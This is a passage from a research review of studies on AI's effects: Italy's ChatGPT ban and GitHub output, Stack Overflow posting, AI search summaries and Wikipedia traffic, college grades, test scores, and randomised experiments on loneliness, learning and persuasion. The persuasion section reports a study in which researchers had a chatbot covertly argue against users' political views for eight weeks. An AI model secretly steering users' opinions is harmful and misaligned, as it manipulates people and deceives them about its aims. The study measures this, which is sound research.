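In Italy, by contrast, a government took away a tool that people already had. At the end of March 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service returned about four weeks later. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied how the ban affected programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days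 before the ban and four after it began, stopping before Easter. They mainly measured whether a person produced any work on a given day.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of the ban (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any output, all users | 23.1% | +0.6 | 0.8 |
| Any output, less experienced users | 23.4% | +1.9 | 1.1 |
| Any output, experienced users | 22.9% | −0.8 | 1.1 |
| Closed a reported problem, experienced users | 2.0% | −0.8 | 0.4 |

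The ban had no clear effect on output overall. Less experienced users (those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later) seem to have produced more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted their proposed changes more often. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners in 2023 lost more time to ChatGPT's mistakes than they saved by using it, though they can't rule out that ChatGPT simply distracted them.

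The estimates in the table depend on letting Italy follow its own straight-line trend over the eight days. Without that trend, output across all users rose by 1.2 points with a standard error of 0.4, so the ban would seem to have made Italian programmers in general more productive. Four days of data before the ban are too few to tell which version is right.

Another problem is that some people could evade the ban. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in Italy on the first working day of the ban and stayed high for most of the week. Use of a hard-to-block part of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 9 percent. GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, also remained available. The estimates therefore reflect a partial loss of one product, and Kreitmeir and Raschky reasonably call them a lower bound. Experienced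 users may have been better at getting around the ban, which would make the two groups look more different than they are.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over four months, using data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. They estimate that losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4 percent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. They found that beginners gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, the opposite of the result for beginners in the ban's first four days.

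The two studies can be reconciled if beginners did well for a few days and then fell behind, and the beginners' gain did shrink after the second day. But a single holiday can distort the results over the longer period, because the ban lasted only about twenty weekdays. One extra public holiday in Italy, such as Liberation Day on 25 April, which is not a holiday in France, removes 5 percent of those weekdays, nearly as much as the estimated loss. Adding more programmers would not solve this, since only one country had a ban.

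### Losing a tool and gaining one

Bonabi and colleagues argue that a sudden loss of access is better for measuring AI's effect than gradual adoption, because everyone loses the tool on the same day and nobody chooses to. A sudden loss does avoid self-selection, but the effect of losing a tool may not be equal and opposite to the effect of gaining it.

Suppose a programmer finished ten tasks a week before using AI and finishes thirteen with it, so AI has raised her output by three. If AI is then banned and she still finishes twelve because of what she learned from it, her output falls by only one. If she has forgotten how to work without it and finishes only eight, her output falls by five. A ban is useful for measuring how dependent people have become on AI, but it doesn't show what they would be like if AI had never arrived.

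Outages raise the same issue but happen far more often than bans. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, assembled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026 and combined it with data from Ethereum, a public blockchain that records the release of each new automated trading program and the trades it makes. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of operators releasing a new trading program fell to 67 percent of its normal level. It was at 66 percent two days later and rebounded on the third day.

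Wu's design includes a good check on whether outages tended to fall on days when the operators were busy elsewhere. If they had, the operators' other work should have slowed too, but they released other kinds of software at the usual rate during outages. Programs already running also traded as usual. A coincidence is also much less likely with hundreds of outages than with one ban in Easter week.

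The rebound suggests that outages mostly delayed work instead of preventing it. Operators may have switched to another provider, and the blockchain does not record such switches. An outage is also too short to change a person's skills. Wu cites a finding that customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. A study of that outage would suggest that the assistant had not helped them, even though it had taught them something. Outage studies could show whether students hand in less homework when a chatbot fails for an afternoon, but not whether years of chatbot use have made them worse writers.

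*AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence on work by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials, 15 to 30 percent in field experiments and generally less in natural experiments such as the Italian ban. They attribute the lower figures to the difficulty of putting AI to use in real workplaces. Partial use and evasion may also help explain them. A natural experiment averages over people who never used the tool and people who found a way around the block, so its estimates would be lower even if AI helped its users just as much.

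### Stack Overflow and the countries without ChatGPT

ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China from the start. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) used this to study Stack Overflow, the largest question-and-answer site for programmers. Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The weekly total had already been falling by about 7,000 a year for years, so some of the fall would have happened anyway.

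They compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites: its Russian-language version, a Chinese site for programmers, and two sites for mathematics, a subject in which the free ChatGPT of the time performed badly. The data run from January 2022 to May 2023. Because the sites differ enormously in size, the regression uses the logarithm of weekly posts, and its estimate of −0.163 (standard error 0.058) converts to a percentage as

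$$1 - e^{-0.163} \approx 15\%$$

This is the average over the six months. The weekly estimates grow as more people adopt ChatGPT and reach about 25 percent by the end of April 2023.

The fall extended beyond easy questions. Posts by first-time posters dropped by about 8 percent relative to the comparison sites, and posts by users with 1 to 100 earlier posts dropped by about 22 percent. Readers' votes on posts hardly changed. Widely used programming languages, which were more common in ChatGPT's training text, tended to lose more posts than rare ones. This pattern is good evidence that ChatGPT caused the fall, since a general loss of interest in Stack Overflow would not obviously be larger for languages with more training text.

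People in Russia and China could still reach ChatGPT through a VPN, as many Italians apparently did. Suppose ChatGPT cut posts by 30 percent on Stack Overflow and by 5 percent on the comparison sites. The estimated fall would be

$$1 - \frac{0.70}{0.95} \approx 26\%$$

so evasion makes the effect look smaller, and Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their 25 percent a lower bound. That holds only if the sites would otherwise have moved together. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a month after the data begin, and the disruption is visible in the series. The result survives when they drop the Russian and Chinese sites, but that leaves only the mathematics sites, whose users may have little in common with programmers.

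Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used a different method and found a similar fall of about 20 percent within 15 weeks. Unlike Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, they found a sharp drop among new users. So the evidence is stronger on the size of the overall decline than on which users stopped posting.

An answer on Stack Overflow helps everyone who later finds it, while an answer from ChatGPT normally helps one person. A decline in public answers is therefore a loss for the wider public, including programmers who never use AI. The design can measure the size of that decline, but not whether programmers as a whole now know more or less.

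The comparison also soon stopped working. By 2024 people in Russia and China had good models of their own, and AI had become much better at mathematics, so the researchers decided not to extend the estimate. By then, weekly posts on Stack Overflow had fallen to about 30,000.

### Google's AI summaries and Wikipedia

Google's AI Overviews, short AI-written answers that appear above the search results, had the longest regional delay of these cases. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024 and began doing so in the European Union in early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used the gap to estimate how much the summaries reduced visits to Wikipedia.

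Wikipedia publishes how many visits each article gets from search engines, but not where the visitors live. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan therefore compared English articles with their German or French versions. About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in countries that did not yet have the summaries. The German comparison covers 499,927 articles.

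| Average monthly visits per article from search engines | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624.5 | 556.8 | −10.8% |

They assumed that traffic would have moved by the same percentage in both languages without the summaries, so the effect is a ratio of ratios:

$$\frac{3{,}559 / 4{,}222}{556.8 / 624.5} - 1 \approx -5.45\%$$

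The French comparison gives −4.82 percent. Using percentages made little difference for towns A and B, but it matters a great deal here. English articles lost 663 visits a month and German ones 68, so subtracting the German loss from the English one would give a loss of 595 visits, or 14 percent of English traffic. It makes no sense to assume that a German article with 624 visits would lose as many readers as an English one with 4,222.

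Not every English reader had access to the summaries. If only the 40 percent who are American did, the fall among them would be about 14 percent (5.45/0.4). The true figure is probably lower, because Google launched the summaries in more countries during 2024.

The main weakness is the short run of data from before the launch. The study covers thirteen months, with no summer before the launch. If American students stop looking things up in June while German pupils are still at school, English traffic would fall relative to German traffic every summer, with or without AI. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also tested how far the trends could diverge for reasons other than AI before the result disappeared. The estimate remains distinguishable from zero if the divergence after the launch is up to 40 percent of the largest change in the gap between the languages in the earlier months, or 35 percent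 for French, but not if it is as large as that change.

Other comparisons give much larger effects. English traffic fell by 16.5 percent relative to Japanese articles in the months before the summaries reached Japan. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) also cites an estimate of about 15 percent for English Wikipedia. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan trust the German and French figures more, because those readers are more like American ones and the comparison covers more months. The summaries probably reduced visits to Wikipedia, but the size of the loss is uncertain by a factor of about three.

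## College grades before and after ChatGPT

When an AI tool launches everywhere at once, researchers can use an exposure design, which compares groups that the launch affected more or less, judged by traits fixed beforehand. For example, ChatGPT became available to a history class and a chemistry class on the same day, but it could write the history students' essays and not take the chemistry students' exam. If it raised grades by doing students' work, grades should have risen more in history.

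Three 2026 studies apply this design to college grades. They suggest that ChatGPT raised grades more in courses with a lot of unsupervised work, though the difference was much smaller than the step from a B to a B+. None of them can measure any effect ChatGPT had on grades in all courses at once.

### An essay course and an exam-hall course

Researchers first give each course an exposure score between 0 and 1, such as the share of the final grade that comes from work done at home. Ideally they take it from a syllabus written before the launch. A lecturer may react to ChatGPT by replacing essays with exams, and a later syllabus would then put the course in the comparison group because of AI. The regression is

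$$Y_{ct} = \alpha_c + \lambda_t + \beta\,(Post_t \times E_c) + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

Y is the average grade in course c in year t, α is the course's permanent level, and λ is the change all courses share in that year. Post is 1 after the launch and 0 before, and E is the exposure score. The coefficient β is how much more grades rose in a fully exposed course than in one with no exposure.

In this invented example, grades run from 0 to 4, the American scale, on which a B is 3.0 and a B+ is 3.3.

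| Course | Exposure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay course | 0.9 | 3.40 | 3.53 | +0.13 |
| Exam-hall course | 0.1 | 3.10 | 3.15 | +0.05 |

Grades rose by 0.08 points more in the essay course, and its exposure is 0.8 higher, so β is 0.08/0.8 = 0.10. As in the television studies, β measures an effect of AI only if grades in the two courses would have followed parallel trends without it.

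### The common effect cancels out

Suppose that without AI every course's average would have risen by g, because lecturers were becoming more generous. AI adds θ in every course, perhaps because students revise with it, and a further β for each unit of exposure. The change in course c is then

$$\Delta Y_c = g + \theta + \beta E_c$$

and the difference between the two courses is

$$(g + \theta + 0.9\beta) - (g + \theta + 0.1\beta) = 0.8\beta$$

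The regression's year term λ absorbs both the common effect θ and g. In the example, β = 0.10 and g + θ = 0.04, but the data cannot separate g from θ.

| | If g = 0.04 | If g = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Common effect of AI (θ) | 0 | −0.08 |
| Total effect of AI, essay course | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Total effect of AI, exam-hall course | +0.01 | −0.07 |

Both columns fit the grades exactly. In the left column, AI raised grades in both courses. In the right column, AI made students do worse in both courses, but AI-written essays hid the decline in the essay course.

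### Three universities

Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026), in *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, studied about 37,000 students at an Israeli university from 2018 to 2024. They called a course AI-compatible if at least 40 percent of the grade came from presentations, coursework or exams done at home, and incompatible if at most 10 percent did. Between the year before ChatGPT and the first year after it, grades rose 0.97 points out of 100 more in AI-compatible courses than in incompatible ones (standard error 0.29). By the second year, they had risen 1.48 points more (standard error 0.41). The gains were largest among weaker students, and the chance of failing fell by about 30 percent.

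These estimates are less reliable than they look. When Hausman and colleagues matched each AI-compatible course with a similar incompatible one, the second-year gain fell to between 0.5 and 0.75 points and could have been due to chance.

*Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) covers 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses at a public university in Texas, every autumn from 2018 to 2025. Chirikov's exposure score is the share of a course's required tasks that involve writing or coding. A language model extracted this information from syllabi published three months before ChatGPT's release. He estimated that courses made up only of writing and coding tasks differed from courses with none by 0.12 grade points (standard error 0.05) and by 13 percentage points in the share of A grades (standard error 3).

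Few courses score near the top of that scale. The average score is 0.24, which implies a gain of about 0.03 grade points and 3 percentage points in the share of A grades. Nearly all of the exposure comes from writing tasks. Only 7 percent of the courses had any coding task, and the estimate for coding alone is too imprecise to be useful.

*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study, covering 122,663 students and 1,391 courses at a university in the American Midwest from 2016 to 2025. The researchers scored each course by the share of the final grade that comes from unsupervised work. They took this share from 2019 syllabi because most courses changed their assessment during the pandemic.

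The pandemic is the main difficulty in their study. Courses went online in 2020 and returned gradually, so the return overlapped with the arrival of ChatGPT. From 2020 to 2022, grades in fully exposed courses were 0.060 points lower than before the pandemic, relative to courses with no exposure. After 2022 they were 0.010 points higher. The effect of AI depends on s, the share of the pandemic gap that would have remained without it:

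$$0.010 - s \times (-0.060)$$

If the gap would have closed without AI (s = 0), AI raised grades by an estimated 0.01 points (standard error 0.045). If the whole gap would have remained (s = 1), the estimate is 0.07 points (standard error 0.024). Zumel Dumlao and colleagues do not choose between these assumptions, but they can rule out gains above 0.11 points, a little over a third of the step from B to B+.

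The table shows the three studies on the scale of 0 to 4, using their conversions.

| Study | Comparison | Difference in grades (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Hausman and colleagues | AI-compatible and incompatible courses, first year | +0.04 (0.01) or +0.10 (0.03), depending on the conversion |
| Chirikov | Some writing or coding tasks, and none | +0.03 (0.02) |
| Zumel Dumlao and colleagues, pandemic gap closes | More than two thirds unsupervised, and less than one third | −0.02 (0.03) |
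| Zumel Dumlao and colleagues, pandemic gap remains | Same | +0.05 (0.02) |

The studies disagree more about what to conclude than about the size of the differences they find. Hausman and colleagues and Chirikov both warn that grades are losing their value as a signal of skill, while Zumel Dumlao and colleagues think that differences this small should calm such fears. But AI could have raised grades a lot in all courses and still left only small differences between them. In the Midwestern university's courses, grades rose by 0.14 points on average between the years before the pandemic and the years after ChatGPT's release. That rise mostly continued an older trend, and it includes any effect AI had on all courses.

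### What else changed in exposed courses

The result can depend on which year's syllabi are used to calculate the exposure score. Assuming that the pandemic gap closed, Zumel Dumlao and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.01 points with 2019 syllabi, 0.08 with 2022 syllabi, and 0.12 with an average over 2020 to 2022. Chirikov used 2022 syllabi, but he scored tasks, which may have changed less during the pandemic than grade weights did, and his estimates barely moved when he left out autumn 2020. The pandemic could still have affected his results, because a course could have kept its pandemic assignments until 2022 and dropped them later.

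A slow drift in grades is also hard to rule out. Chirikov found no significant differences in earlier trends. But Zumel Dumlao and colleagues calculated that in their own data a drift of 0.013 points a semester would produce a false effect of 0.12, as large as Chirikov's estimate. They also calculated that their check of earlier trends would detect such a drift only half the time. At their university, A grades had been growing more common in exposed courses since 2016.

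The way lecturers mark can hide ChatGPT's effect on students' work. If a lecturer always gives A grades to the best 30 percent of a class, the average cannot rise even if the essays improve. Hausman and colleagues found gains of 1.2 and 1.6 points in courses without standardised grading, and no significant change in courses with it. Lecturers might also mark essays more harshly once they suspect AI. In both cases the estimate includes the lecturers' response, and ChatGPT's effect on the submitted work may be larger.

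Strong students may have moved into essay courses after 2022, which would raise grades there without any help from AI. Chirikov found no significant change in enrolment in exposed courses, but his data do not show who enrolled. The other two studies can follow the same student across courses, which accounts for differences in general ability. This would not account for students who use ChatGPT choosing only the essay courses where it works best.

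At the Midwestern university, unsupervised work made up at most half of the median student's grade before the pandemic, nearly all of it in autumn 2020, and about 60 percent just before ChatGPT's release. It has since ranged from 50 to 63 percent, so there was no large shift back to supervised exams.

In their main analysis, Hausman and colleagues rescored each course every year, so a course could change groups. When they kept each course's score fixed, the second-year estimate fell from 0.011 to 0.003 per unit of their exposure index, and the lower estimate is indistinguishable from zero. Part of their main result may therefore come from courses that changed how they assessed students.

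### Whether AI did the work

Higher grades could mean that students learned more, or that AI did the work and their skills stayed the same. Chirikov tested this by splitting courses at the median weight of homework in the final grade. Learning from AI should help students in exams too, whereas having AI write their assignments should raise grades only in courses where homework counts for a lot. The exposure effect on the share of A grades was 1.7 points (standard error 4.6) in courses with a low homework weight and 16 points larger (standard error 6.4) in courses with a high one.

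That favours the view that AI did students' work, but not conclusively. The same test on average grades gives an extra 0.13 points with a standard error of 0.10, which could be chance. An AI tool that taught students to write better essays would also raise grades most where essays count most. Chirikov's placebo test on oral presentations, which AI cannot give, found no significant effect, but its estimate for A grades, 6 points with a standard error of 9, is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for writing. Hausman and colleagues counted presentations as AI-compatible, presumably because a student can prepare one with AI.

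Hausman and colleagues compared second-year students who had taken AI-compatible introductory courses after ChatGPT's release with students who had started before it. With controls, the later group scored 0.9 points higher in advanced AI-compatible courses (standard error 0.2) and 0.5 points lower in advanced incompatible ones (standard error 0.35). Lower scores in incompatible courses are what one would expect if AI had replaced learning, but this difference is not statistically significant.

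If AI did most of the work, grades should also separate strong students from weak ones less well. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues tested this with admission test scores. Before the pandemic, a student who scored 100 points higher on the SAT than a classmate earned a grade 0.21 points higher on average. The researchers did not detect a greater weakening of this link in exposed courses, and they can rule out an extra weakening of more than about a sixth.

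The link did weaken across all courses, though. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues infer that AI was not the cause, because courses exposed to AI were no different from the others. But AI would produce the same pattern if it affected all courses equally. The university also made admission tests optional in 2020, which could explain the weakening.

The student ratings are also inconclusive. If students were handing their work to AI, they should have rated the workload of exposed courses lower. On a five-point scale, the workload rating fell by 0.27 assuming the pandemic gap closed, and by 0.03, which could be chance, assuming it remained. Students' ratings of how much a course had advanced their understanding did not change significantly under either assumption.

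### Tests taken without AI

A national test that students sit without AI avoids some of these problems, because every student answers similar questions and no lecturer adjusts the marks to the class. If coursework grades rose in exposed places while test scores stayed flat or fell, it would be hard to argue that students had learned more.

*Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) uses an exposure design to compare test scores across American regions. Google searches for ChatGPT fell in the summers of 2023 and 2024, when schools were closed. The study takes a larger summer drop as a sign that more of a region's ChatGPT use was for schoolwork, and examines whether high-school students in those regions did better or worse on tests.

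The data show no clear difference in test results between regions that used ChatGPT more for schoolwork and regions that used it less. A region one standard deviation higher in school use had 0.2 percentage points more pupils meeting the standard in mathematics, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.7 to +1.2. Some estimates for single grades and subjects are positive and others negative. In a placebo test on pupils aged roughly 8 to 14, most of them probably too young to use ChatGPT much for schoolwork, the estimates were also close to zero. This suggests that regions with heavy school use were not recovering from the pandemic faster or slower than others.

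The summer drop measures the share of ChatGPT use that is for study, including use by college students, not the amount of such use. Both years of data also come after ChatGPT's release, so the study can't compare each region's scores before and after it. If ChatGPT lowered scores equally everywhere, the estimate would still be zero.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 secondary pupils in one Chinese county for up to 30 months, comparing those who started using AI with those who never did. About six months after starting, users' homework scores were 18 percent higher and their monthly closed-book exam scores 20 percent lower. Pupils who had used AI for two years or more scored 18 to 24 percent lower on the entrance exams for high school and college. Randomised experiments have found a similar gap between scores in AI-assisted practice and in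 unassisted exams.

We would expect this pattern if AI did the homework. But the pupils reported their own starting dates in a June 2025 survey, although teachers had told them to check when they had registered with their AI tools. Pupils also chose when to start, and one who has stopped caring about school might take up AI for that reason. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils who weren't using AI ever had a fall of 20 percent within six months, even in 2022 and 2023, when most pupils had not yet started. That makes this explanation less likely, but the size of the effect, 1.4 standard deviations of pupils' average scores, is still hard to accept. It is nearly three times the gain from the Perry preschool programme.

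National tests could reveal a large effect shared by all regions, which regional comparisons can't. If most pupils in a country had lost a fifth of their exam marks, the fall in the national average would be obvious without a comparison group. A small shared effect would be much harder to see, because recovery from the pandemic and changes to the tests also move the average.

### From grades to voting

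To study voting or community life this way, researchers would need a trait, fixed before November 2022, that predicts how much AI could change the outcome. They would also need records from several years before then showing that the outcome had been changing in parallel for people with more and less of the trait. Grades are convenient to study because researchers can tell directly from a syllabus which work AI can do. They have no comparable source for how easily AI can change whether someone votes or joins a club.

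Region is the most obvious replacement, since turnout is available by area. Suppose that using AI makes a person two percentage points less likely to vote, and that 45 percent of adults use it in one region and 35 percent in another. AI then lowers turnout by 0.9 points in the first region and 0.7 in the second. Comparing the regions shows only the 0.2-point gap. To estimate the national loss of about 0.8 points, a researcher has to assume that AI did not affect non-users, which would be wrong if AI-written campaign messages reached everyone. Regions with heavy use also tend to be richer, and their turnout may have been changing for other reasons.

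Age gives a much bigger contrast, since Europeans aged 16 to 24 use generative AI at about twice the average rate. People can't change their age in response to AI, which removes one source of bias. But candidates, housing costs and almost everything else that changes in politics also affect young and old voters differently, and a country has only a handful of age groups to compare.

Researchers can score occupations by the share of their tasks that AI could help with. Hausman and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could affect at least 10 percent of tasks for 80 percent of workers, so few occupations would be untouched. These scores also measure exposure at work. If office workers stopped going to meetings after 2022, they might have done so because they lost their jobs or worked from home, rather than because they were talking to a chatbot in the evening.

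An exposure measure can also stop working. The summer drop in ChatGPT searches disappeared in 2025. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* attributes this to a surge in personal use, which masked the seasonal pattern in school use. Personal use is the kind most likely to affect friendship and community life, and a measure built on schoolwork or office tasks would be of little help in identifying the heaviest personal users.

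## Randomised experiments that give or withdraw AI

Researchers don't need a measure of exposure if they can decide who uses AI. In a randomised experiment, they recruit volunteers and randomly assign them to use a tool or do without it. Keen students and lonely people should then be about equally common in both groups, so the difference between the groups afterwards estimates the tool's effect without assuming parallel trends.

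Most of these experiments are short, and the participants still live among people whose use of AI has not changed. In 2026 researchers published experiments of this kind on loneliness, learning and political persuasion. They give better evidence than surveys about what AI does to one person within a few weeks, but very little about what happens when a whole school or town takes it up.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

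Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for two weeks and 319, the comparison group, to stop for one day. Because both groups had to give up AI, both knew what the study was about, which makes it less likely that only one of them gave the answers it thought the researchers wanted.

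A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Of those in the two-week group who finished the study, 81 percent complied fully. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and about 3 percent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, so few of them were losing a chatbot companion.

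| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.05 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | −0.16 | 0.02 |

General wellbeing, mood and working hours did not change significantly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people who cannot ask a chatbot for a recipe ask a relative instead. People in the two-week group described something like this in about 8 percent of their written comments, and reported little or no change in their social lives in 42 percent.

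The effect on loneliness is small and uncertain. If the p-value is two-sided, the 95 percent interval for the fall in loneliness runs from about 0.01 to about 0.19. The researchers planned the sample to detect effects of 0.3 or more.

People also dropped out at different rates. In the two-week group 86 percent completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent in the one-day group, perhaps because the first group had more money at stake. If sociable people in the one-day group were the quickest to lose interest, those who stayed would be lonelier than the group as a whole, and giving up AI would look better than it was. The 12 points of extra dropouts would have had to be about

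$$0.10 \times \frac{86}{12} \approx 0.7$$

standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed to produce the whole effect in the final survey. That is a big gap, so dropout probably doesn't explain everything, but a gap half that size would explain half of the effect. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the data to allow for dropouts.

The result two weeks after the experiment is harder to interpret. By then everyone could use AI again, and account records shared by some participants showed no significant difference in use between the groups. If using AI makes people lonely and stopping simply reverses this, the gap in loneliness should have begun to close. Perhaps people kept up new habits, such as phoning a friend. The two-week group also said they were using AI less than before, though the records don't clearly confirm it. A short break may have effects other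 than reversing those of AI use.

A longer break might also have had a larger effect, since the gap in daily social contact widened during the two weeks, or the novelty might have worn off. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, which would make sense if AI changes habits slowly. But people chose when to sign up, so early users may differ from later ones in other ways.

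### Learning with and without a chatbot

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) ran the opposite kind of experiment, giving AI to some students and then testing all of them without it. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. AI was available to 107 of them, including a ChatGPT account already open on their computer, and the other 104 could not use it. Everyone took a short test without AI straight afterwards. About a week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, both without AI.

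| Work done without AI | Average without earlier AI access | Effect of earlier AI access | In standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day | 56.3% correct | +7.2 points | +0.28 | 0.02 |
| Test a week later | 50.0% correct | +3.9 points | +0.21 | 0.07 |
| Essay a week later | 4.5 out of 10 | +0.3 points | +0.24 | 0.08 |

These are intention-to-treat effects, because about 30 percent of the students who were allowed to use AI didn't. Both groups spent about the same time on the task, but students with AI access spent less of it writing and more reading and searching.

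The gain on the first test is partly in doubt because students with AI access were more likely to break the rules during it. Leaving out the students who admitted this cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules a week later, but by then the gains were small enough to be due to chance. The uncertainty is probably also larger than reported. Contractor and Reyes assigned AI by room, with two rooms in each of eight time slots, but their standard errors treat students as independent, even though a noisy room or a helpful supervisor would have affected everyone in the room.

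Even so, the result fits other experiments. Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.08 to 0.29) across 14 earlier experiments that tested learners without AI.

The laboratory result seems to contradict the Chinese study, in which pupils' exam scores fell by about 20 percent after they started using AI. Time may explain part of the difference. Students in the laboratory had little else to do, so AI could not save them any work, whereas pupils at home can finish early and do something else. According to Contractor and Reyes, the loss in the Chinese study was concentrated among the pupils who finished their homework fastest, and AI users who spent as long on it as non-users scored the same.

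How students use AI seems to matter too. Most users asked it to explain things. About 9 percent had it do the work, and their essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above the comparison group's while they had AI, but 0.14 below a week later. These were only six or seven people, though, and they chose to use AI that way, so this comparison has the same self-selection problem as a survey. Experiments that randomly choose which learners are encouraged to think for themselves are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, which used a tutor that withheld answers, written guidance or something similar. In four of them, this raised later unaided scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

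Students without AI access guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured effect. Surveys that ask students whether AI helps them learn may therefore mostly record their expectations.

Each student studied a single topic for at most 35 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether four years of writing with AI makes someone a worse writer. The students also used GPT-4o, and better models write better essays, which makes it more tempting to let the AI do the work.

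### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a company could change users' political views by secretly instructing its chatbot to do so. They built their own chatbot, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, gave them four weeks to get used to the chatbot, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

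For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against the existing views of 1,422 people on universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. It did this at most once per conversation, and only when a subject such as jobs or taxes gave it a natural opening. Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without this instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but their final survey included one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

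The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes towards the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations, with an interval from zero to 0.069, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If participants had voted on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have moved the result by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation by 21 points.

One reason for the small effect is that people rarely gave the chatbot an opening. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and by the end 60 percent had seen at least one. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who met an argument on the assigned side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who met one because of the instruction was about

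$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the shortage of openings is not the whole explanation. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings met more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, yet they changed their minds no more. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

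The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately but measured the effects of many of the covert arguments weeks after people had read them. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the 0.36 effect lasted. In an earlier test on the same platform, the chatbot argued in favour of social media, and the effect was 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.21 after three weeks, still six times the covert effect.

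The covert group was also more likely than the ordinary group to say the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 standard deviations, and was less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder might change more minds, but it would also be easier to catch.

### Volunteers and payment

Random assignment makes the groups comparable with each other, but it doesn't make the volunteers similar to everyone else.

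| Experiment | People approached | People taking part | Main payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 7,900 ChatGPT users on a survey site | 625 | $80 for two weeks without AI, or $5.71 for one day |
| Contractor and Reyes | Students at one college | 211 | $50 for attending both sessions, plus lottery tickets for correct answers and good essays |
| Velez and colleagues | 4.97 million voters, by email | 3,160 | $4 for each week with at least ten conversations |

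Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who can't do their jobs without it would want far more, so the study leaves out many of those who depend on AI most. Velez and colleagues invited voters to take part, and fewer than one in a thousand signed up. Those who did were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general. The researchers also warned participants in the consent form that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them harder to persuade.

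Payment can change the behaviour that an experiment is meant to measure. In the persuasion experiment, people had ten conversations a week partly because the researchers paid for them, which probably gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than it would normally have. In the learning experiment, students earned lottery tickets for knowledge as well as for a good essay. An ordinary assignment rewards only the essay, so students have more reason to let AI write it. The people who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks earned about $74 more than the others, and some may have gone out more because of the extra money, although their general mood did not improve.

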